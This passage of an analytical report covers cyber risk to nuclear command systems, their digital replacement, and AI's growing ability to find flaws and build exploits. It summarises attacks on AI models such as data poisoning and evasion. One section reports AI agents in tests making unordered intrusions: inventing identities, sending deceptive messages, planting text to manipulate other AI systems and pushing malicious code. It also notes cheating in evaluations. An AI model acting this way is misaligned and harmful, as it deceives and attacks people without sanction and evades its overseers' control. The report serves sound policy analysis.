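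In 2022, between the two breaches, Congress's auditors reported that the NNSA had not fully adopted the basic practices the government requires for managing cyber risk. It was furthest behind on the computers that control factory and building equipment. Three of the seven contractors that run its sites did not believe their contracts required them to check their subcontractors' cybersecurity, which is a concern because an attacker could gain a lot by compromising a supplier.

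### How much concern the record supports

Lin's survey makes the fullest case for concern, but Lin begins by largely accepting the view of many senior officers that the cyber threat to the existing NC3 system is "fairly minimal". He credits the system's isolation more than its age. Engineers connect even new components to an old network of dedicated, hard-wired links that have little contact with the outside world. He mainly fears that the replacement programmes will end this isolation.

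Lin also worries about problems that already exist. He argues that users nearly always prefer more functions to more security, and that they bypass security measures that get in the way of their work. The officials in GAO's 2018 audit agreed that cybersecurity was important and were confident that they had dealt with it. Lin once watched an Army exercise in which the opposing force was supposed to be free to use any tactics, but its hackers told him that they had been tightly restricted. He also thinks it highly likely that at least some important nuclear databases are kept in unprotected spreadsheets on somebody's work computer, though this is a guess from long experience and he offers no example. He judges the warhead complex, where the two NNSA breaches happened, to be better protected than the Defense Department's part of the nuclear enterprise.

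Auditors and testers look for flaws, so a competent audit of almost any large organisation would probably produce a long list of them. Their reports contain little information about how many attacks the defenders stop, or whether a crew could work around a failure by hand. Turning a flaw into a usable attack also takes further work, for the reasons that Gartzke and Lindsay give about NORAD. Lin himself notes that the existing NC3 system has never failed catastrophically and that its operators have had decades to correct its faults. No intruder is publicly known to have taken control of a nuclear weapon or of the system that commands it.

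The people who supply the evidence have interests that could bias it in either direction. Sceptics of cyberwar, with whom Gartzke and Lindsay mostly agree, point out that government agencies and security companies stand to profit from alarm. Programme managers have reasons to play problems down, so Lin wants the results of realistic attack exercises to go to the people who oversee the managers as well.

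### Evidence from other countries

Britain has published no comparable test results for its Trident submarines, and the public case about their vulnerability rests on argument. In *Hacking UK Trident*, a 2017 paper for a London think tank, Stanislav Abaimov and Paul Ingram accept that a submarine on patrol has no connection to the internet. They are concerned about what happens before it sails, because people have to design, program, update and repair its computers ashore. Unal and Lewis identified the same weak point in port maintenance. An intruder could plausibly get in this way, but nobody has shown publicly that one has.

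For Russia, the best evidence is historical. Burr cites interviews with former Soviet officers and defense officials, who were so worried that an American first strike would destroy their command system that they built a partly automatic system to ensure retaliation. Their worry may have been justified. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents that purported to describe CANOPY WING, a secret US programme to block Soviet communications just before an attack and give false orders using computer-simulated voices, among other methods. Gartzke and Lindsay treat the details as sketchy. If the documents were genuine, they show that American planners wanted to interfere with Soviet command, but not whether they could have done it. On the present system, Gartzke and Lindsay repeat a 2004 report that some Russian nuclear command equipment still ran on punch cards, which would at least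 frustrate modern hacking techniques.

China, India, Pakistan and North Korea have released no audits comparable to the American ones. Gartzke and Lindsay expect other nuclear powers to have problems similar to or worse than those of the United States, and suggest that the systems of a newcomer such as North Korea may be easier to penetrate. Their guess is reasonable, but a poorer state's command system may also have fewer computers to attack.

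### What secrecy hides

Much of the American record is not public. One GAO report lists, among earlier work, a classified February 2014 report on the overall performance of NC3 and its "operational gaps". That report could describe weaknesses much worse than any made public, or it could equally describe backups that worked and tests that the system passed, which officials would have good reason to keep from an enemy. Published accounts of flaws also go out of date, because a government that repairs a flaw seldom announces it.

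Successful intrusions are even harder to observe. An intruder who wants to keep access will avoid drawing attention, and the weapons tests suggest that operators may not notice. A state that discovers an intruder in its nuclear networks may prefer not to admit it, either to watch what the intruder does or to avoid looking weak. The lack of any public case is therefore rather poor evidence that nobody has gained access, though it is decent evidence that no intrusion has caused a nuclear disaster.

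In a law for fiscal year 2018, Congress required the defense secretary to assess the cyber resilience of the nuclear command system every year. The resulting assessment would come closest to settling how vulnerable the American system is. Three years later Congress demanded a comprehensive plan to deal with the problems the assessment had identified, including a plan for defending NC3 against cyberattack. Lin reads this as a sign that the first assessment may have worried the people who saw it, but his only evidence is the wording of the law.

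## The digital replacement of old nuclear command systems

Lin mainly fears that new equipment will end the isolation that has protected older US nuclear command systems. The United States is now buying that equipment. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) expects the modernisation of command posts, communications and early warning to cost $79 billion between 2025 and 2034. Operating the systems brings the total to $154 billion, about half of it for early warning. The final cost will probably be higher, because these figures exclude overruns. The office adds a separate $129 billion for likely overruns across all US nuclear forces.

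### The old equipment and its replacements

Much of the equipment is old. Minuteman III, the US land-based missile, has been in service for more than 50 years, and GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025) warns that the Air Force may need it for another 25 because its successor, Sentinel, is late and increasingly expensive. That would keep Minuteman in service until 2050, 14 years longer than planned, according to Military Times (2026). GAO also sees a risk that parts for the annual flight tests will run short. Air Force officials told GAO they were confident the missile could last. But the Arms Control Association's *GAO: 'Feasible' to Operate Minuteman III Through 2050* reports that they also listed unknowns, including diodes, resistors and capacitors in the ground equipment that could degrade to unacceptable levels.

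Hays writes that planners can no longer treat space as a sanctuary because China and Russia are testing and deploying weapons that could attack satellites. A former head of Strategic Command called the current warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". US radar coverage also has a gap to the south, and a hypersonic glider could approach from that direction.

The table gives the state of the main programmes, from GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, and from Hays.

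| Programme | Purpose | Cost and schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Next-generation infrared satellites, high orbit | Detect missile launches | First of two finished in January 2026, four months late; launch no earlier than October 2026; sensor payload about $340 million over budget |
| Next-generation infrared satellites, polar orbit | Detect launches from the far north | Launches planned for September 2028 and September 2030 |
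| Survivable Airborne Operations Center | Flying command post for the president and senior leaders | $13 billion contract awarded in 2024 |
| E-130J aircraft | Relays orders to submarines | Production decision delayed by about a year |
| Sentinel | New land-based missile, with new launch centres and command links | Return to full development planned for December 2026; fielding in the early 2030s |
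| Evolved Strategic Satcom | Protected satellite links for nuclear orders | $2.8 billion contract for the first two satellites in 2025; to replace the current satellites by the 2030s |

Software causes much of the trouble. The company building the sensor payload for the high-orbit satellites blames its overrun on complex software and engineering problems, and it began working around the clock after tests found many anomalies. Sentinel's programmers have written about 18 percent of their code, a share that has hardly changed since late 2024 because the team went back to work out what the software needs to do. Sentinel also has no approved cybersecurity strategy, although officials plan to update the existing one when full development resumes. Engineers are designing the launch centres now, and security is usually cheaper to design in than to add later, though the lack of an approved strategy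 does not show that Sentinel will be insecure.

New equipment can also contain old technology. In an earlier assessment, quoted in TWZ's *Choice Of C-130 For New Navy 'Doomsday Plane' Questioned In Watchdog Report*, GAO criticised the Navy for assuming that the E-130J could run for decades on "legacy technologies", when many weapons have been retired early because they became obsolete. The Navy told GAO in 2026 that it was now building the aircraft to allow upgrades. GAO replied that the Navy had supplied no documents to support this and that GAO's own analysis suggested otherwise.

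The new systems will also have more networks to connect to. Terminals in command posts and aircraft already link nuclear commanders to protected satellites that carry mostly conventional traffic. The Pentagon is also building Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) to share data among all the US armed services and key allies. In 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide CJADC2 investments and measure progress. One of the CJADC2 strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, and AI is central to the part of the strategy that covers making sense of incoming data (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). "Integrate" could mean anything from a one-way feed of warning data to fully shared networks, which would have very different security implications.

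Other states publish much less. Russia has been launching a new generation of warning satellites since 2015 and replacing Soviet-era radars. Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile-warning system. China's system is largely new, so its operators do not have to connect it to decades-old warning computers, but they have little experience of how it fails.

### How replacement changes the attack surface

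An old command link might consist of a buried cable with fixed-function circuits at each end. An intruder would have to dig up the cable or enter a guarded building to reach it, and the circuits would have no program to rewrite.

When engineers replace the old circuits with computers, the command link depends on code, and any large body of code contains mistakes. Officials on the Sentinel missile programme say that the amount of code needing nuclear certification already exceeds their projections. To save money, the engineers use common processors and operating systems. A flaw found in a bank's computers may therefore also exist in the launch centre, and attackers can buy the same components to practise on.

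The new computers need updates, and sending a technician to every site is slow. Remote maintenance is faster, but anyone who takes over the maintenance channel can use it to deliver their own software. If the military also moves data processing to a cloud, meaning shared computers in large data centres, attackers have a reason to deceive or bribe the administrators of those centres. Each new contractor adds staff with access and machines that build the software. The SolarWinds hackers got into US government networks through this kind of supplier.

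Public sources don't show how far each of these changes will reach into the launch system, which matters because remote updates to a launch computer are much more dangerous than remote updates to a spare-parts database. Hays locates much of the risk at the points where old equipment connects to new. If Minuteman stays in service until 2050, the Air Force could be running old and new missile systems side by side for many years.

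### What digital systems do better

A simple old circuit may accept any signal that has the right form. A modern one can encrypt each message, check who sent it and reject it if it was altered on the way. It can also log who connected and what they did, which would help operators avoid mistaking intrusions for ordinary crashes, a problem GAO found in 2018. Engineers can often fix flaws in a modern circuit with new code instead of new hardware.

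Redundancy should also improve, since the Pentagon is adding many smaller tracking satellites in several orbits. The extra satellites help less against an intruder who finds a flaw they all share.

The newest programmes have not adopted every modern defence. The polar warning satellites will not fully implement zero trust, a design in which a network assumes that an intruder may already be inside and repeatedly checks every user and device. Officials set the satellites' requirements before the standard existed, and they say that strict access controls, constant monitoring and dividing up the network will give similar protection. The high-orbit programme went through four cybersecurity tests and a tabletop exercise in 2025. Its managers reported no significant findings, which is encouraging, though this is the programme's own account.

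### Were the old systems safe because they were old?

Hays accepts that older designs reduce exposure to some modern attacks. An intruder can't send malicious code to a circuit that runs no code, and few people now know how the oldest equipment works.

Lin attributes the old system's security more to its isolation than to its age, and he seems to be right. If engineers connected a 1970s computer to the internet, its age would protect it only until an attacker learned how it worked, whereas a new computer on an isolated network would still be hard to reach. Calling the old system "analogue" is also imprecise, because it has used digital computers for decades, among them those that produced the false warnings of 1979 and 1980.

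Old equipment also has security problems. It may keep no useful record of an intrusion. As parts wear out it fails more often, and each time a crew has to work out why the system has gone silent. If the original manufacturer has closed, the military has to find another supplier or have someone copy the part, and either gives an attacker a chance to tamper with it. The older system was probably safer from remote attack than its digital replacement, but more likely to break down and no safer from an insider. A replacement could keep most of the protection against remote attack if its designers kept it isolated, but it would lose some of the convenience that makes digital systems attractive.

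### Why flaws take so long to fix

An office can often fix a known software flaw within days, but a fix to a nuclear system must first pass nuclear certification. Hays describes this as a formal process to ensure that a system will perform exactly as intended, even in an extreme crisis. The detailed rules are classified. Certifiers have good reason to be slow, since a careless update could stop a missile from launching or weaken a safeguard against launching it by mistake.

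Software certification can delay a new weapon even before anyone finds flaws to patch. The Air Force's new nuclear cruise missile had received 12 of its 14 planned software releases by early 2026, but officials still listed certification as a risk. GAO warned that any extra software needed to meet certification requirements could delay the programme.

Alert duty slows updates. The Air Force cannot take all its missiles off alert at once, so it would have to update them in batches, and the force would run two versions of the software for a while. A submarine on patrol may have to wait until it returns to port. Engineers can send new code to a satellite but cannot replace its processor.

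Long service lives make these problems worse. A system designed today may still be running in 2070, long after its suppliers have stopped supporting its software. A design can also fall behind quickly, as the polar satellites' did when a new security standard overtook it years before their first launch. If AI makes flaws quicker to find, the delay between discovery and repair becomes more dangerous, and certification does not automatically get faster.

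One possible remedy is to separate the code that controls launch from the rest of the software, so that engineers can patch the rest without recertifying the whole system. Sentinel's managers say modular design is one of its key principles. The separation will help only if an intruder in one module cannot get into another.

### Quantum-resistant encryption

Some changes will be necessary even if nobody finds a flaw. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods that computers now use to agree on secret keys and sign software. In 2022 the National Security Agency published replacement algorithms for national security systems, and a presidential memorandum set a goal of dealing with most of the risk across the US government by 2035.

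Replacing the encryption starts with an inventory, because many organisations don't know everywhere they use it. Engineers then have to change both ends of every affected link, or make each end support old and new methods for a time. If the encryption is built into a chip, they must replace the chip. Each change may require certification again. The new equipment should allow for another change later, in case cryptographers find weaknesses in the new methods.

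Quantum-resistant digital signatures can also be too large for slow links. The strongest version of one new standard produces signatures of about 4,600 bytes, compared with about 100 for a common older method. At 200 bits a second, the old signature would take four seconds to send and the new one about three minutes. This delay could matter for submarines, whose links are slow. Designers can avoid the problem by using secret keys that both sides hold in advance. Quantum computers threaten these keys much less, and nuclear forces probably rely on them already.

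Software signatures may therefore be the more urgent concern. Someone who could forge one could make a malicious update look genuine. The risk from recorded messages depends on their content. A launch order loses its value within the hour, but a weapon design stolen today could still be useful if someone decrypts it in 2040.

### AI components as targets

Hays describes a future in which AI combines readings from many radars and satellites, assigns sensors to incoming missiles and keeps tracking the missiles when some sensors fail. This could reduce false alarms, but the AI system would also be a new target for attackers.

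*Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (Saltini, 2024) describes several kinds of attack on AI models. In data poisoning, an attacker alters a model's training data so that it learns a wrong pattern. In evasion, the attacker changes the model's input rather than the model itself, for instance by modifying drone images to hide a mobile missile launcher. Attackers can also extract information about how a model works, which helps them to fool it, or disable it altogether. Saltini adds that making a model more robust often reduces its performance somewhat, and that fixing one weakness may worsen another.

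Poisoning a warning model would be difficult, because the military controls the training data. But nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to rely partly on simulations, and the simulation software would then need as much protection as the model. Evasion may not require an intrusion, because a state can disguise its own launchers and let the other side's satellites collect the misleading images. But it would have trouble knowing whether the disguise worked against a secret model. Saltini argues that attacking AI often takes less expertise than building it, though this is probably truer of models that anyone can buy and test.

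Shared AI models could weaken the rule that a warning needs two independent sources. Suppose one centre analyses infrared data, another analyses radar data, and both adapt the same commercial model. The sensors would still rely on different physics, but a hidden flaw in the model could push both analyses towards the same mistake. Officers would see two matching reports and might reasonably trust them. Using different models, or keeping conventional software on one channel, would reduce this risk.

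It is also unclear how anyone would certify such a component. Traditional certification assumes that engineers can specify what a system should do and test whether it does. Fujimoto and Benz argue that arms inspectors can check weapons with physical measurements, while researchers have no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. Hays worries that the military is fielding distributed sensor networks faster than anyone can settle how to certify them or how much weight to give their data relative to data from certified satellites.

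US officials plan to use AI to support decisions but not to make them. In March 2025 the head of Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, told the Senate that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Congress had already said in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine and the rule that people must take positive action to carry it out.

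These commitments rule out a machine that launches by itself, but they allow AI in warning, intelligence and planning. Even if Cotton's word "informing" covers those uses, a human who reads an AI-written summary is in the loop even when the summary is wrong. Saltini points out that a state could keep AI out of its nuclear command system entirely and still feed that system intelligence produced by a compromised model in a conventional system.

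In 2024, China joined the United States in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that China's 2025 white paper on arms control returned to broader wording about human control of "relevant weapon systems". SIPRI also reports that retired military experts in India have called for human oversight and transparency.

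### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, a state systematically checks its nuclear systems for ways they could cause mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* stresses that a government can do this without negotiating with anyone. This is an advantage while arms control is going badly, because a safer Russian warning system benefits Americans even if the United States does nothing in return.

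The United States held such a review in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022, Congress ordered a new independent review of the safety, security and reliability of US nuclear weapons and their command systems. Very little about its findings is public. It is understandable to keep a list of weaknesses secret, but outsiders therefore cannot tell how closely the reviewers looked at AI or whether anyone has acted on their advice.

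In September 2026, Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for a new generation of fail-safe reviews, covering AI, in every nuclear-armed state. Her article, *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), argues that a promise of human control is not enough when leaders depend on assessments that AI has produced, or when AI has sped events up so much that people have to rely on it to keep pace. She wants reviewers to find out where AI is already in use, including in intelligence, targeting and cyber operations, and to question older assumptions, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that tests can show whether they are safe.

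The idea has some support outside the United States. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* lists a 2026 joint statement by the network, the European Leadership Network, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Grandview Institution, a think tank in Beijing. None of these groups is a government, and a government that held a review would have little reason to share its findings with rivals.

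Timing may be a harder problem. The two American reviews were about 30 years apart, but a military might replace an AI model every few months. A review of the current model would soon be out of date, so reviewers would probably do better to examine the rules for adding a new model to the system and who has the power to refuse it.

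## What AI adds to attack and defence

In 2024 the best AI models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. In April 2026 a model took over a simulated company network from start to finish, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Both findings come from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models.

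The US company Anthropic at first gave the model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected companies and open-source developers. This effort, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair important software before similar models became widely available. A successor, Mythos 5, followed in June. Most of the detailed public measurements date from April to July 2026, and developers have released stronger models since, so the figures probably understate what AI can do now.

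To disrupt a nuclear command system, an intruder would have to learn about the target, find a flaw, build an exploit, gain access, stay hidden and produce an effect at the right time. AI already helps a great deal with finding flaws and building exploits. There is much less evidence that it helps with the later stages.

### From research to a working exploit

AI agents, meaning models that use software tools and carry out long tasks alone, can piece together scattered clues about a target. AISI put one in a sealed-off test environment. Despite the testers' countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. An intelligence service could use agents in the same way on contract notices, job advertisements and conference papers about a nuclear programme. This would save analysts a lot of reading,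 but those documents may not contain the layout of a classified network.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's simple method for finding flaws. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and ask the model to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, identifies possible mistakes, runs the program to check them, and repeats this until it produces a bug report or stops without one. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, along with several dozen other findings.

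It is less clear how much of this ability was new. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so people may have been searching harder. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview stands out more for raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

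The improvement in building exploits is much clearer. Anthropic tried two models on the same set of flaws in the Firefox browser. The older one, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. However, Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a flaw in the kind of software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart, but could not turn it into a working exploit. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure exploit building, and estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

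AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with an 80 percent success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview then exceeded that trend, completing the six longest tasks on every attempt. AISI capped the amount of text that models could process per task, which lowers their scores, but it has also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which could raise them.

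Developers can restrict who uses a closed model but not an open-weight one, which anyone can download, run privately and strip of its safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks as of October 2026. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two earlier models four to seven months behind, with the larger gap on long, multi-step attacks. The two estimates use different tests, so they do not show that the gap is growing. One attempt at a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's older models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

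The US, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies warned in June that AI was making cyber threats faster, larger and more sophisticated. Uren (2026) infers in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the agencies no longer think AI's cyber capabilities can be kept from hostile users. The large nuclear powers already employ skilled hackers, so cheap models mostly save them expert time, but states with few specialists may gain more.

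### Access, concealment and timing

AISI's two simulated networks come closest to testing a whole operation. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture. The other, "Cooling Tower", requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. On a separate set of end-to-end tasks, Mythos 5 succeeded 37 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 29 percent, according to figures Epoch AI collected.

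Both AISI exercises begin with the intruder already inside the network, so they measure how well a model moves around it, not how well it gets in. AI can plausibly help an attacker get in by writing convincing messages to many employees at once or by building exploits for internet-facing equipment, but neither method would give physical access to a cable inside a guarded building.

The ability of AI models to avoid detection is almost untested, because the simulated networks have no active defenders and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and it plans harder tests with live monitoring. An intruder preparing for a nuclear crisis might have to stay unnoticed for years, and these experiments tested nothing close to that.

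The difference between a flaw and a usable weapon matters most for the timed effect. AI is well suited to finding flaws because each failed attempt costs little. The run that found the old OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but it was one of a thousand, and nobody could have known beforehand which one would find it. The model can also check many of its findings automatically, because triggering the flaw crashes the program. Criminals can similarly try many companies and make money from the few that are careless.

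Someone who wants to stop a missile launch at a chosen minute can't rely on repeated attempts. The flaw has to exist in the exact version of the software on the target, the intruder's access has to last until that minute, and the damage has to continue long enough to matter. Mythos Preview succeeded on Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, an attacker with ten independent tries would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once, but an attacker with a single try would fail 70 percent of the time.

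The attacker's odds also fall as the number of targets grows. If an exploit works 90 percent of the time on each of five separate links, and the results are independent, all five will fail only 59 percent of the time. If all five run the same faulty software, the results are not independent and the attacker's odds improve. Better models will probably raise the success rate for each link, but they will not reveal a sixth link that the attacker does not know exists.

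### How much carries over to nuclear command

The short answer in Inkstick's podcast episode *Can you hack a nuke* is that nuclear weapons and their command systems are all vulnerable to cyberattack because they all use computers. That is true but incomplete. How much AI helps an attacker depends heavily on which part of the nuclear enterprise they attack.

| Stage | Contractors, suppliers and ordinary military networks | Isolated nuclear command systems |
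|---|---|---|
| Learning about the target | Much of the material is public or on connected computers | Layouts are secret, so AI has little to analyse |
| Finding a flaw | Attackers can buy or download the same software | Attackers first need a copy of the bespoke code |
| Building an exploit | Attackers can test on the same products | Attackers lack a realistic copy to test on |
| Gaining access | Often possible over the internet | Usually takes an insider, a supplier or physical entry |
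| Staying hidden | Depends on how closely the owner watches the network | Unusual traffic may stand out, and instructions from outside may not get in |
| Producing a timed effect | Can delay maintenance or production | Has to overcome backups and human checks |

Bespoke code gives less protection than it used to. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can also analyse commercial programs whose source code is secret, by working from the compiled program. To protect its launch software from such a model, a state therefore has to stop attackers from obtaining any copy of the program, including those on contractors' computers. AI probably makes breaches of contractors more damaging, because studying a stolen program used to take scarce experts a long time.

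The lack of a test copy is harder to overcome. The model usually works by guessing, running the program and guessing again, which it cannot do without a copy to run. A rich state could build a replica of a rival's command centre from stolen designs, but it would not know which details it had got wrong.

Where nuclear systems use ordinary operating systems, attackers may not have to find vulnerabilities themselves, because a published fix reveals the flaw it repairs. According to Epoch AI, the AI model GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that were publicly readable but had not yet reached users. Firefox users get their updates soon afterwards, but a nuclear system that needs certification for every change could stay exposed for much longer, with isolation as its main protection.

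An attacker could also target civilian infrastructure instead of military computers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI* warns that electricity and other critical infrastructure often depend on antiquated software. Command posts have backups and could still communicate during a power cut, but it could disable some of the commercial links that nuclear command uses in peacetime, without officers knowing why.

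### Faster finding, slower fixing

Defenders can use the same models, and they start with the source code, a working copy and permission to test. This is an advantage for secret nuclear software, because the owner's AI can examine code that the attacker's AI cannot. The owner would not want to send that code to a company over the internet, but AISI notes that people can run open-weight models privately, without any data going back to the developer. Defenders could therefore use open-weight models inside isolated networks, although these models also threaten those networks.

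Some companies report large gains from AI code review. Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Glasswing partner, said it did a year's worth of attack testing in under three weeks, and Anthropic reports that one of its releases contained over five times as many patches as usual. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, though they concede attackers could have the advantage at first.

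There is less evidence about monitoring. Only one of the fifteen or so tests that Epoch AI collected is explicitly about defence. It has a model read reports about hackers and write rules for detecting them. AI monitoring may suit nuclear networks, because their traffic is presumably limited and regular. But crews would learn to ignore a detector that raised many false alarms, as happened in one of GAO's weapons tests.

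Automated repair has done worse than automated discovery. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to patch six complex, serious flaws under various conditions. Few of the patches closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. The models often blocked only some routes to a flaw, or passed the tests without removing the cause. The researchers, who work for the security company 1Password, chose hard cases, so the models might do better on routine flaws. In a launch computer, though, a small unintended change in behaviour could be worse than the original flaw.

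Repair is also slow when people do it. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software, in which a reviewer at the security company VulnCheck found only 217 entries marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the total at 37,966 findings. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 of them since September, but only 15 fixes.

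The comparison exaggerates the backlog of dangerous flaws because most entries are candidates that nobody has checked. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gave a total of over 29,000, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. About 2,000 of the findings in VulnCheck's count were duplicates or withdrawn. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI site, reports that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

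Even so, the shortage of human labour seems real. Anthropic says human checking is its bottleneck. The volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software then have to judge each report, and curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service. In *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Todd reports a similar view among experts outside the company. A nuclear command that scanned its own code with AI could expect the same problem, with slower repairs. Its list of confirmed but unrepaired flaws would also be extremely valuable to spies.

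### Outages from hurried patching

Patching quickly carries its own risk. On 17 November 2026, the US National Security Agency lost an internal network it uses to communicate classified information. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives two official descriptions of the cause. The agency said the network went down during scheduled routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the patching of flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and said some systems had failed to "come back up". AI had helped find the PHP flaws the month before.

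Outages also hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration that month. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage. Officials have linked only the NSA outage to patching AI-found flaws, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole series to AI.

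The NSA case matters for nuclear command because a secure government network failed without an attacker. The same month, someone breached an unclassified CIA system. Officials had time to tell the failure from the attack. In a military crisis they might not, particularly if there were real intrusions elsewhere. A state could reduce this risk by patching its backup systems at different times and avoiding non-essential updates during a crisis, although waiting would leave known flaws open when they are most dangerous.

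### Intrusions nobody ordered

AI models have also attacked real targets without being told to. In the summer of 2026 AISI disclosed that agents running Claude Mythos 5 in a routine cyber test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. *Inside AISI's AI Cyber Evaluation Incident* (Blake, 2026) reports that the model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by inventing identities, sending the developers deceptive messages and planting text meant to manipulate other AI systems. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The testers had deliberately set permissive conditions, so ordinary users may be much less likely to see such behaviour. On the day of AISI's disclosure, OpenAI disclosed a separate case in which a model entered a real website during a test.

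The problem does not seem to be going away with newer models. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's previous models did.

AISI is part of the British government. If its agents had picked a software supplier to the Russian defence ministry as their target, Russian investigators might have traced a patient, deceptive supply-chain attack back to Britain. The true explanation, that nobody had ordered it, would have sounded like a poor excuse. Intelligence services that use AI agents for espionage would run a similar risk. An agent told to collect information from a conventional military network could follow a connection into a system that also carried nuclear warnings. If the victim mistook this for preparation to attack and used nuclear weapons, the result would be inadvertent escalation,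 set off by an intrusion that no official had chosen.

A stray agent is unlikely to reach a launch centre, because it would face the same physical barriers as a human hacker. The cases disclosed by AISI and OpenAI involved targets on the open internet. Such an accident is more plausible at a supplier, or in an open-source component that military contractors also use.

### Does a model like Mythos undermine deterrence?

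Mythos Preview found exploitable flaws in every major operating system, and nuclear command systems increasingly run on common software. One could argue that AI therefore threatens nuclear deterrence, because a state with such a model could find a way to stop its rival from retaliating.

The premises are mostly sound, but the conclusion does not follow from them. A flaw in an operating system does not give an attacker a way into an isolated network, or any assurance that the exploit will work when it is needed. The attacker would also have to disable nearly all of the rival's forces, since even a few surviving missiles could destroy cities. Anthropic's published results are for software that its researchers could copy and run as often as they liked, and nobody has published a comparable test on a nuclear command system.

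Comparing AI with nuclear weapons can also mislead about how easily the capability spreads. *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (Krishnan, 2026), an article about AI and Chinese state-sponsored campaigns against US infrastructure, makes the comparison in its title, apparently as a metaphor. A bomb needs scarce material and large factories, whereas AI cyber skills spread within about half a year to models that anyone can download, so no state is likely to keep a monopoly on them for long.

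A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. During those months, a government cannot know what vulnerabilities a rival has found with its best unreleased model, or whether any are in nuclear systems. That doubt could reduce a leader's confidence in the country's own forces even without an intrusion.

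## Whether a cyberattack could disarm a nuclear-armed state

Some argue that a state with a large lead in AI could disarm a major nuclear power by combining cyber intrusions with better sensors and weapons. The intrusions would slow the rival's response, and the sensors would find the submarines and mobile missiles that have always been expected to survive a first strike. Hardly anyone argues that hacking alone could disarm such a power.

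### The case that AI could end mutual deterrence

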